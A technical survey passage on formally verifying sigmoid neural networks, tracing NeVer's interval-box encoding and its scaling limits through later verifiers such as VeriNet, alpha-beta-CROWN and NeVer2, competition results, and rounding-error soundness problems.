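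The number of clauses in the formula grows roughly in proportion to the number of boxes, with about 55 clauses per box at both of the finer settings. The time grows much faster. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the number of clauses rises 12-fold and the time 233-fold. The next tenfold reduction raises the number of clauses 15-fold and the time more than 3,000-fold. The time grows as the number of clauses to the power 2.2 in the first step and 3.0 in the second, so no single power fits both.

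Some of the extra work appears even with one neuron. In the earlier example, HySAT had to find where σ(2x) can reach 0.8 for x between −2 and 2, and it eliminated seven boxes before it stopped. It would have to eliminate 107 boxes with p = 0.05 and 1,076 with p = 0.005, for a slightly more accurate answer.

### Choices multiply across neurons

In a counterexample, each neuron's weighted sum falls in one of that neuron's boxes. To prove safety, the solver must rule out every combination of boxes that could produce a forbidden output. Even at the coarsest setting in the table, with ten boxes per neuron, each additional neuron multiplies the number of combinations by ten, so three neurons have 10³ combinations and twenty have 10²⁰.

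HySAT can eliminate a whole group of combinations with one conflict instead of examining each one, but the measured times suggest that this helped little once the boxes were narrow. The time divided by the number of combinations is nearly the same at p = 0.05 (5.4 microseconds) and p = 0.005 (5.0 microseconds). This agreement could be chance, and at p = 0.5 the figure is 130 microseconds, perhaps because starting the solver takes up much of the 0.13 seconds. A plausible reason for the agreement is that a constraint HySAT learns from a conflict between narrow boxes may exclude only a small part of the search.

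For a network with few inputs, 10²⁰ is too pessimistic. The arm has six inputs and three hidden neurons, so the three weighted sums can in general vary independently. Twenty sums cannot, because six numbers determine them all. The nine boundaries between a neuron's ten boxes are parallel cuts through the six-dimensional input space. Twenty neurons make 180 such cuts, which divide the space into at most

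Σᵢ₌₀⁶ C(20, i) · 9ⁱ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁰

regions, where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of 20. Each region corresponds to one combination of boxes that some input can actually produce.

This removes all but one in several billion of the combinations, but it leaves about as many as the three-neuron network has at p = 0.005, where the check took 27 hours. HySAT also has trouble recognizing the impossible combinations. Suppose two neurons have the sums

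y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and y₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 1,

with each input between −2 and 2. If y₁ is in the box from 0 to 0.5, y₂ is at least 1, so it cannot be in the box from −0.5 to 0. Interval propagation does not find this contradiction, because each equation on its own allows every input its full range. HySAT has to split the inputs to discover it.

A faster solver would not have made it possible to verify much larger networks. Lindsey Kuper notes in her 2016 blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* that iSAT3 was between ten and a hundred times faster than iSAT on average. If the time is proportional to the number of combinations, a solver a hundred times faster could handle only two more neurons in the same time.

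### Larger networks can need smaller boxes

Adding neurons can also increase the number of boxes each neuron needs. The boxes can shift the output at any one input by at most (p/4)Σ|cⱼ|, and this sum gains a term with every hidden neuron. Suppose all output weights are 1 or −1 and the true output stays 0.05 inside the safety bounds. With three neurons, the error bound guarantees a proof once p is 0.067, which takes 126 boxes per neuron, or 378 in total. With twenty neurons, the same guarantee requires p to be 0.01, which takes 1,200 boxes per neuron, or 24,000 in total. Having about seven times as many neurons therefore requires about 63 times as many boxes.

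This calculation assumes that the weights stay the same size. A wider network could keep Σ|cⱼ| constant by using many small weights, though ordinary training isn't designed to do that. NeVer also often succeeds with boxes much larger than those the error bound calls for.

More hidden layers would cause a different problem, because errors from one layer enter the next. NeVer accepts only one hidden layer, but the same boxes could cover the sigmoids in a deeper network. Suppose the absolute values of each later neuron's input weights add up to W. If the outputs of one layer are wrong by at most e, a weighted sum in the next layer is wrong by at most We. The sigmoid reduces this to at most We/4, since its slope never exceeds ¼, and the next box adds up to p/4. The new error bound is therefore

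(W/4)e + p/4.

For W = 8 and p = 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.375 after two, 0.875 after three and 1.875 after four. A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, so an error bound above 1 is useless. Reducing the four-layer bound to 0.125 would require p = 0.033.

### Other solvers, same kind of formula

Since NeVer's formulas are linear, a solver with exact linear arithmetic could have replaced HySAT. It would immediately detect the contradiction between y₁ and y₂ above by doubling the first equation and comparing it with the second. Once such a solver has picked a box for each neuron, it can check the combination by linear programming, without splitting any inputs, but it still has to search through the combinations.

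In their 2011 conference comparison, Pulina and Tacchella tested several SMT solvers on encodings of MLP safety problems. They found the encodings hard for the best solvers of the time, which limited what they could verify in practice. In their longer 2012 evaluation, they called MLP verification an "outstanding challenge for SMT solvers". So replacing HySAT was not enough to make the method practical for larger networks.

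Leofante and colleagues wrote in their 2018 survey that the networks in these early studies had tens of activation functions, and that the encoding hardly scales to the deep networks in use by then.

Other papers give different sizes. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) gives six nodes for the 2010 work. The robot-arm network has ten nodes in total (six inputs, three hidden neurons and one output), so the six probably refers to the inputs, which do no computation. Grundt and colleagues write that earlier approaches handled networks of 20 to 300 nodes. The 300 comes from Reluplex, a 2017 solver for ReLU networks, and the 20 must refer to Pulina and Tacchella, whose 2010 and 2012 papers are the only others that Grundt and colleagues cite for this range. The 2012 article is also known elsewhere for stopping at 20 hidden neurons, which is consistent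 with the survey's "tens". Most likely, the networks had three hidden neurons in 2010 and up to about 20 in 2012.

### The cart and the pole

If the boxes were the main obstacle, the solver should do better with the real sigmoid. Scheibler and colleagues tried this in 2015 with iSAT3, on the network that balances a pole on a cart. The network takes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, has two hidden layers, and outputs the force to apply to the cart. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* gives its size as 26 nodes.

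Scheibler and colleagues wanted to verify the controller together with the physics. They used bounded model checking, which looks for a violation within a fixed number of time steps, here 20 milliseconds each. Each step adds another copy of the network and the equations of motion to the formula. The limits were 900 seconds and 8,000 megabytes of memory.

The next table compares the direct encoding with the dedicated routines written to replace it. The property concerns which states the system can reach from a given starting range.

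| Time steps | Direct encoding: time (s) | Direct encoding: variables | Dedicated routines: time (s) | Dedicated routines: variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 46,907 | 0.34 | 145 |
| 2 | 95.10 | 116,497 | 0.36 | 253 |
| 3 | 660.12 | 187,804 | 0.40 | 361 |
| 4 | over 900 | 258,198 | 0.43 | 469 |
| 500 | out of memory | 16.7 million | 75.32 | 69,037 |

The solver could compute 60 milliseconds ahead with the direct encoding and ten seconds ahead with the dedicated routines, although the longest run needed 1,024-bit precision to keep the rounded intervals from growing too wide. A harder property required reasoning backwards from a set of states. For that property, the solver completed two steps in 78 seconds with the direct encoding but ran out of time on three. With the dedicated routines, it completed ten steps in 1.74 seconds.

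Removing the boxes was therefore not enough either. However, much of the difficulty in this experiment comes from the physics. Each time step includes ten rounds of numerical integration, which alone produce over 400 constraints, so the results do not isolate the difficulty caused by the sigmoids.

The one-step formula has nearly 47,000 variables, only slightly fewer than NeVer's robot-arm formula at p = 0.005, yet iSAT3 solved it in two seconds, whereas HySAT took 27 hours on the robot-arm formula. The solvers, computers and properties were all different, but a large number of variables is evidently not enough to make a formula slow to solve.

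Scheibler and colleagues wrote that, even with the dedicated routines, the solver could handle only fairly short horizons and very basic safety properties.

### Boxes against the real sigmoid

Grundt and colleagues made the fairest comparison in 2022, when they ran the same solver on the same networks, with and without boxes. Each network takes the speed and position of a moving train and the position of a stationary train ahead, and decides whether the moving train must make an emergency stop. The correct rule is to brake if stopping 400 metres short of the stationary train would take a deceleration of more than 0.7 m/s². At 25 m/s, the train needs 25²/(2 × 0.7), or about 446 metres, to stop at that rate, so it must brake once the gap is below 846 metres.

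They trained 16 networks on 200,000 examples of this rule. The networks have two to five hidden layers of 12, 25, 50 or 100 neurons each, for a total of 24 to 500 hidden neurons. For each network, iSAT had to determine whether the advice is always to brake under four different restrictions on the inputs. In one case the trains were 20 kilometres apart, so a good network should not always advise braking. In another they were less than 800 metres apart and the speed was above 25 m/s, so the network should always advise braking.

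Each of the 64 problems had a limit of four hours per encoding:

| Encoding of the sigmoid | Finished runs | Total time (days) | Average time of finished runs (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated routine | 36 | 4.87 | 8 |
| Basic operations and the exponential | 32 | 5.74 | 18 |
| Boxes of width 0.5 | 26 | 7.14 | 45 |

The total counts each unfinished run as four hours, and the averages in the last column leave those hours out. The averages cover different sets of problems, so they are only a rough guide. In many runs the boxes were about ten or more times slower than the dedicated routine, but in some they were much faster.

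The boxes also produced weaker answers. For trains within 800 metres of each other, both direct encodings led to proofs for the two-layer networks with 25 and 50 neurons per layer. With boxes, iSAT could not prove the property for any of the 16 networks. Of those two, it returned an inconclusive candidate solution for one and ran out of time on the other.

Grundt and colleagues suspect that the boxes make the Boolean part of the problem too complicated, but did not test this explanation. Their version has 34 boxes per neuron, so a network with 500 hidden neurons needs 17,000 implications. Errors that accumulate across layers probably contributed to the missing proofs, since every network tested had at least two hidden layers.

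The experiment is somewhat unfair to NeVer, which was not designed for several layers and would have refined the boxes after an inconclusive answer. But refinement adds boxes, and at width 0.5 the solver already failed to finish 38 of the 64 runs. Smaller boxes probably would not have helped with those.

iSAT also took a very long time to prepare formulas with long sums, which make up much of a neural network. This preparation came before the search, and the time it took grew exponentially with the number of terms. Grundt and colleagues traced the problem to the lopsided way iSAT stored the sums and fixed it by grouping the terms evenly, which also sped up the search.

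They then gave the improved solver a harder task without the boxes, which they had abandoned. It had to prove that the network always advises braking when the moving train is within 400 metres of the other one and travelling at between 20 and 80 m/s. iSAT finished eight of the 16 networks and proved six safe with the dedicated routine, compared with four finished and two proved safe with basic operations.

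The number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. The largest networks with a proof had 200 hidden neurons, in two layers of 100 or four layers of 50, but neither encoding gave a proof for the network with 48 hidden neurons in four layers of 12.

Both the boxes and the solver limited NeVer, so replacing only one was not enough. HySAT and wide boxes worked together for a network with three neurons, but neither could handle a hundred times as many neurons over the full range of inputs.

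### The size of the question

Covering the full range of inputs is a large part of the difficulty, and a narrower property can be much easier to check. This is relevant to Kuper's 2016 objections, which concerned both the size of the network and the property.

Kuper compared the arm's network, which had three hidden neurons and learned from 141 examples, with those in a beginner's tutorial on recognizing handwritten digits. The tutorial's networks have tens or hundreds of neurons per layer and learn from 60,000 images of 784 pixels each. Competitive image classifiers had tens of millions of parameters, compared with 25 for the arm's network. She added that repair would be impractical for such large networks because it requires repeated retraining, and a single training run can take days or weeks. She thought verification without repair could still be useful, since the network is trained only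 once.

She also found the output-range property "kind of boring", since a program can simply clamp the output. The 2012 article partly answers this with a property called local safety, which Kuper describes, from a quick look, as a requirement that inputs close to a training example produce outputs close to that example's output. For an example with input x* and correct output t*, one can write this as

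if |xᵢ − xᵢ*| ≤ δ for every i, then |ν(x) − t*| ≤ ε.

Clamping cannot guarantee this, because an output may be within the overall range and still be far from t*.

The article also includes a more convincing robot arm example. Its network predicts internal forces and torques from the positions and speeds of the joints, a calculation much harder to do by hand than finding the position of the arm's end. In her later post, *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"*, Kuper concluded that the follow-up addressed only some of her concerns.

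Local safety is also easier to check with boxes. If the inputs can vary only a little, each neuron's weighted sum stays in a short interval. When that interval is at most 0.5 wide and p = 0.5, the sum can usually reach only two boxes, or three near a tail. Twenty neurons with two boxes each have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, instead of 10²⁰.

Sensitivity, another property in the 2012 article, lacks this advantage if it has to hold everywhere. It limits how much the output can differ between two nearby inputs, so the obvious formula contains two copies of the network. The solver then has to handle twice as many neurons and consider pairs of inputs anywhere in the permitted range, not just in a small region.

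Grundt and colleagues' second set of networks, which classify handwritten digits, shows how much a small input region helps. The networks have 784 inputs and either 588 or 1,176 hidden neurons. For each of 20 images, iSAT had to prove that no other digit could score as high as the correct one if each pixel changed by at most 1 percent of its range. Grundt and colleagues split each proof into nine problems, one for each wrong digit, for a total of 360 across the two networks.

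Using the real sigmoid, iSAT proved 119 of them with the dedicated routine and 118 with basic operations. The rest timed out after four hours. The proofs were split almost equally between the two networks, although one is twice the size of the other. iSAT, a descendant of HySAT, could thus prove a property of a network with over a thousand sigmoid neurons, provided it concerned a tiny neighbourhood of one image and a single wrong answer.

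Such proofs cover very little of the input space. Regions around all 141 of the arm's examples, each spanning a tenth of every joint's range, would together cover at most 0.014 percent of the box of permitted inputs. They would probably miss the joint angles where the network predicted 0.484 m instead of 0.17 m. Kuper was impressed by the scale of the 2016 method of Huang and colleagues, which handles much larger networks by working through one layer at a time, but she considered it a serious limitation that the method checks only a region around a particular input.

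In 2018, Leofante and colleagues predicted that general-purpose tools were unlikely to verify complex modern networks, and called for solvers that exploit a network's layered structure. Research on general-purpose SMT solvers continued, with Pulina still involved, and Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina published two papers on them in 2023. *Verifying Neural Networks with SMT* applied them to computer vision networks with non-linear activation functions. *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks* tested several solvers on predictive maintenance networks that use sensor data from an electric motor.

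## How later verifiers bound sigmoids and refine

Later verifiers replaced both of NeVer's main parts. They enclose the sigmoid between two sloped lines instead of in flat boxes. After a false alarm, they refine the neurons that contribute most to it instead of the whole model.

### Two lines instead of a box

Between 0.5 and 1, the sigmoid bends downwards, so the chord, the straight line joining its two ends, lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. The chord rises from 0.622 to 0.731, and the tangent at the midpoint rises from 0.625 to 0.734. The gap between the two lines never exceeds 0.0026, whereas NeVer's box over the same interval is 0.125 high. For negative inputs the sigmoid bends upwards, so the chord lies above the curve and the tangent below it.

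The advantage grows as the interval gets narrower. The gap between two straight lines is largest at one end of the interval. The chord meets the curve there, so the largest gap equals the tangent's distance from the curve. By Taylor's theorem, on an interval of width w this distance is at most ½M(w/2)², where M is the largest size of the sigmoid's second derivative, 1/(6√3) or about 0.096. So, on either side of zero,

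gap ≤ Mw²/8 ≈ 0.012w², while the box height is w/4.

Halving the width of an interval halves the height of the box but divides the limit on the gap between the lines by four. To keep the error below 0.003 along the whole curve, NeVer would need boxes 0.012 wide, or about 970 per neuron. A verifier that uses lines can do this with 24 pieces of width 0.5 and a flat box for each tail.

A verifier that uses lines does not need to cover the whole curve in advance. It calculates the range of each neuron's weighted sum and draws one pair of lines over that range, so the solver has no boxes to choose between. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020), worked out which upper line leaves the smallest area between itself and the curve:

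1. Use the chord if it stays above the curve.
2. Otherwise, use the tangent at the midpoint of the range if that stays above the curve.
3. Otherwise, use the tangent that passes through the curve's left end point.

The lower line follows the same rules in mirror image. The third rule covers many ranges that include zero. For a sum between −2 and 2, it gives two parallel lines only 0.055 apart, although the sigmoid rises by 0.76 over that range.

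Lines also preserve much of the relationship between neurons that intervals lose. The two-neuron network from earlier, ν(x) = σ(2x) − σ(2x − 2) with x between −2 and 2, shows how. The three rules give, to three decimals,

0.400 + 0.291x ≤ σ(2x) ≤ 0.600 + 0.291x,

0.119 + 0.210x ≤ σ(2x − 2) ≤ 0.442 + 0.220x.

Subtracting the second neuron's lower line from the first neuron's upper line gives an upper limit on the output of 0.481 + 0.081x. Most of the dependence on x cancels, and the limit peaks at about 0.64, at x = 2. The lower limit, −0.042 + 0.071x, never falls below about −0.18. This single pass therefore proves the safety bounds [−0.2, 0.7]. With boxes, a single pass could not prove bounds tighter than [−0.863, 0.980], however small p was.

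### Splitting the neuron that matters most

Henriksen and Lomuscio built these lines into a program called VeriNet. It mostly checks local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same answer for every input close to a given one. VeriNet propagates the lines through the network layer by layer to bound the outputs by linear functions of the inputs. A linear-programming solver then looks for an input at which these bounds allow a wrong class to score highest. If no such input exists, the network is robust around the given input.

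If the solver finds a counterexample, VeriNet runs the real network on it, as NeVer did. If the counterexample is spurious, VeriNet starts a gradient descent search from that point before trying refinement, changing the input step by step to make the wrong class more likely. In tests on ReLU networks for handwritten digits, VeriNet took less than a second to find each unsafe case it identified, and only one of them required refinement.

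If the search fails, VeriNet splits the range of one neuron in two and handles each half separately. It calculates how much the gap between each neuron's bounding lines loosens the bounds on the competing outputs, and splits the neuron with the largest effect first. NeVer instead refines its abstraction uniformly.

VeriNet splits a sigmoid's input range at the point where the output is halfway between its values at the two ends. For inputs between −6 and 2, this point is about −0.23, near the steepest part of the curve. Halving the range would put the split at −2, leaving most of the rise in one half.

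VeriNet saves computation by storing only the lower line for each neuron, together with the largest gap to the upper line. This loosens some bounds. For the two-neuron network, the lower limit falls from −0.18 to −0.22, so VeriNet would have to split a neuron to prove the bound of −0.2.

With enough time and exact arithmetic, splitting always determines whether a ReLU network satisfies the property. VeriNet has no such guarantee for sigmoid networks, because a sigmoid is curved on every interval, however short, so linear bounds on it always leave some error. That error shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so each split reduces it by a larger factor than it would with boxes.

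Henriksen and Lomuscio tested VeriNet on two digit classifiers, each with 3,000 hidden neurons. One used sigmoids and the other used tanh, a similar S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The tests let each pixel change by at most 0.5 to 3 percent of its range and gave VeriNet an hour per image. VeriNet proved significantly more images safe than DeepPoly, an earlier method that also uses linear bounds but does not refine them. Henriksen and Lomuscio attribute most of the improvement to their choice of lines. These networks have a thousand times as many hidden neurons as the robot arm's, but each proof covers only small changes to one image.

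The leading current verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines the same two ideas and runs on graphics processors. It adjusts the position of the lines by gradient ascent so that they suit the property being verified as well as the curve. It also uses the limits created by each split to recalculate the bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the tutorial that recommends certified training, is about this program.

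Its method for splitting sigmoids comes from *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024). A ReLU neuron has an obvious splitting point at zero, but a smooth function has none, so the method finds good splitting points in advance by optimization and stores them in a lookup table. It also covers tanh, sine and operations that combine several values, such as the multiplications in transformers.

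### Merging neurons and separating them again

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, by Yizhak Elboher and colleagues, keeps the activation function exact and makes the network smaller instead. Its rule for choosing what to refine resembles one that NeVer could have used.

Suppose an output is the sum of three ReLU neurons,

max(0, x + 2y) + max(0, 4x + y) + max(0, 4x + 2y),

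with x and y between 0 and 1. Its largest value is 14, and the task is to prove that it stays below 16. Merging all three neurons means taking the largest weight for each input, which gives 4x + 2y, and counting the result three times. Since x and y are never negative, the merged neuron is at least as large as each original, so the small network's output is never below the real one. It reaches 18 at x = y = 1, where the real network gives 14, so this counterexample is spurious.

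At that point, merging has changed the first neuron's x term from 1 to 4, more than any other term, so the method separates the first neuron and leaves the other two merged. The new maximum is 2 × 6 + 3 = 15, which proves the bound with two neurons instead of three. In a large network, the saving can be much greater if the proof needs only a few separations.

Real networks also have negative weights, which can reverse the direction of the error. The method handles them by first grouping neurons by whether increasing a neuron raises or lowers the output. For neurons that lower it, the method uses the smallest weights instead of the largest. The framework was designed for ReLU networks, but the basic inequality would also hold for sigmoids, since they never decrease.

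After each separation, the solver originally had to verify the new network from the beginning. NeVer wasted work in the same way whenever it built a new formula with smaller boxes. *Neural Network Verification Using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) addresses this problem. Its solver records parts of the search in which the refined network is guaranteed to behave correctly, and skips them in the next round.

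### NeVer2

Pulina and Tacchella also moved away from boxes. In *NeVer2*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2024) present a program they developed with Pulina and Tacchella. In its graphical interface, users draw a network as a chain of blocks, train it, attach a property and start verification. A separate library, pyNeVer, does the verification.

NeVer2 keeps the 2010 definition of a consistent abstraction but describes sets of values by stars instead of intervals. A star consists of all the points

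c + Vx, for every x that satisfies Cx ≤ d,

where c is a centre, the columns of V are directions, and the inequalities limit how far one can go in each direction. With centre (0, 0), the single direction (1, 1) and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the star is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which intervals would widen to the whole unit square.

Weighted sums cause no loss of precision, because NeVer2 only has to transform the centre and the directions. At a ReLU neuron, it solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest sum in the star. If the sum cannot be negative, the star stays as it is. If the sum cannot be positive, that coordinate becomes zero. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and NeVer2 offers three ways to continue:

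- The complete mode splits the star at zero for every unstable neuron. The result is exact, but the number of stars can double each time.
- The over-approximate mode keeps a single star and encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines. This adds one variable per unstable neuron, so the linear programs grow.
- The mixed mode ranks the unstable neurons in each layer by the area between their lines, splits the star at the worst one, and approximates the rest.

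The mixed mode adds precision where the bounds are loosest, without waiting for a counterexample. Its ranking is less targeted than VeriNet's, because a neuron with a large area may have little influence on the output. pyNeVer also includes a verification strategy with refinement, but the published comparison covers only these three modes.

Demarchi and colleagues compared them with α,β-CROWN and with NNV, another verifier based on stars. The 59 networks had between 30 and 768 neurons, and each problem had a 15-minute time limit. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, and the others mostly control vehicles or simulated machines.

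| Problems | Total | α,β-CROWN | NNV | NeVer2, complete | NeVer2, mixed | NeVer2, over-approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 172 | 170 | 61 | 100 | 78 | 61 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 15 | – | – | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Cartpole | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Lunar Lander | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 18 | 18 |
| Dubins Rejoin | 96 | 96 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Drone hovering | 16 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
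| All | 499 | 482 | 271 | 332 | 196 | 179 |

For the mixed and over-approximate modes, the table counts only proofs of safety, since a failed proof may be due to the approximation. Both modes therefore score zero on the cruise-control and drone problems, where every property is false. Splitting one neuron per layer added 17 proofs, all on ACAS Xu.

α,β-CROWN is well ahead overall. It could not read the cruise-control problems, whose permitted inputs do not form a box, and it stopped early on two ACAS Xu problems because of a memory leak. It solved all the others. Dubins Rejoin shows the cost of complete splitting most clearly. Its network has 256 neurons in the first layer alone, and NeVer2 finished only six of the 96 problems. Its success on cruise control is a real advantage, though, because requirements on physical systems often link several inputs.

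The library has abstract versions of sigmoid and tanh layers, but Demarchi and colleagues currently limit its use to benchmarks of feed-forward ReLU networks. The comparison therefore does not show how well NeVer's successor handles the sigmoid networks that NeVer was built for.

### Sigmoids in the verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organizers run every program on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Properties use a shared format called VNN-LIB. The competition's 2025 report cites a paper by the four developers of NeVer2 for this format, but NeVer2 did not take part in 2025 or 2026.

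Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 sets of problems. Four include networks with sigmoids, always alongside ReLU neurons:

- **Dist-shift** asks whether a digit classifier still gives the right answer when another network distorts the image.
- **NN4Sys** concerns networks that locate database records, estimate the size of query results or choose the quality of streamed video.
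- **ml4acopf** concerns networks that predict how to run a power grid, and asks how badly a prediction can break the grid's constraints.
- **Yolo** asks whether an object detector still recognizes an object after small changes to the image.

The first three sets contain networks with between 4,000 and 37 million parameters. The robot arm's network had 25. This table gives the number of problems that four of the verifiers solved, when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly:

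| Problems | Total | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dist-shift | 72 | 72 | 72 | 71 | 54 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 194 | 120 | 40 | 17 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 63 | – | 39 | 17 |
| Yolo | 72 | 61 | 52 | 40 | 71 |

Some NN4Sys properties have the same form as NeVer's, requiring every input in one interval to produce an output in another. α,β-CROWN proved all of them, although its developers proposed both the NN4Sys and Yolo problems. Some of the results behind NNV's lead on Yolo may not be proofs, since NNV has a statistical method for large networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees. On a set of image classifiers, 19 of NNV's 190 "safe" answers counted as wrong once the organizers allowed a small tolerance in checking counterexamples.

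The results show that verifiers can now handle sigmoids in networks that are not tiny. The competition had no networks made entirely of sigmoids, and no sigmoid problems whose properties cover a large input range in many dimensions, so the results are weaker evidence for those cases. Smooth operations can still be difficult to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 125 of 200 problems on small vision transformers, which contain the softmax function.

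Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best programs are converging on linear bounds, branch-and-bound and graphics processors. α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2025 and again in 2026, when it finished ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

### Rounding errors and a return to interval solvers

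Most of these programs use ordinary floating-point numbers without rounding their bounds outwards, so a rounding error can make them report an unsafe network as safe. In 2020, Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledged that VeriNet had this weakness, but knew of no published case in which it had affected a robustness result.

In the 2025 competition, each of the 50 problems in one set had a hidden counterexample, so "safe" was always the wrong answer. NeuralSAT answered "safe" 12 times and the verifier CORA 18 times. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the set, found all 50 counterexamples. One cannot tell from the scores whether rounding or ordinary programming errors caused the false proofs. The organizers also found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another.

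They changed the rules for 2026 because allowing a tolerance on the constraints meant that a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the constraints exactly, and a fixed version of a standard program computes the output. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so the result in very close cases still depends on how that program does the computation.

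In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), Tsao and Talbot propose returning to the kind of solver NeVer used. Their program, JET, combines interval constraint propagation, outward rounding and splitting, as HySAT did, but it runs on graphics processors and splits only the inputs. Before each split, it tests the network at the midpoint of the current input box. JET currently handles ReLU neurons, and Tsao and Talbot expect it to accept sigmoids without approximating them with boxes.

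They tested it on nine problems from a set that translates logical formulas into ReLU networks. Every input in a counterexample for these problems must be exactly 0 or 1, so a tiny rounding error can make a verifier miss it. Each program had five minutes. Tsao and Talbot switched off the quick searches for counterexamples that some verifiers run first.

| Program | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
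| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, ordinary processor with safe rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All five wrong answers were "safe" verdicts for networks with a counterexample. These errors are a serious concern, even though α,β-CROWN with its usual settings solved all 100 problems in this set correctly in the 2025 competition. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, but they did not trace the individual cases. PyRAT's results give their explanation some support, since the version with safe rounding made no mistakes, but that version ran out of time on the two problems the other version got wrong.

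A separate test by Tsao and Talbot is less persuasive. They gave a system of equations in six angles to Gurobi, the optimizer that several verifiers use, and to IBEX, an interval solver. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside the intervals that IBEX guaranteed to contain a solution, but by less than 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. An error that small matters only if a property is true or false by an extremely small margin.

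JET's results do not yet test its main promise, because outward rounding matters for safety proofs and JET proved no network safe. Both of its correct answers were counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. NeuralSAT and both versions of PyRAT solved the one small problem that required a safety proof, but JET ran out of time on it. Tsao and Talbot suspect that the number of constraints grows too quickly and that intervals are too imprecise. They plan to replace the intervals with descriptions that preserve the relationships between neurons, as sloped lines and stars do.
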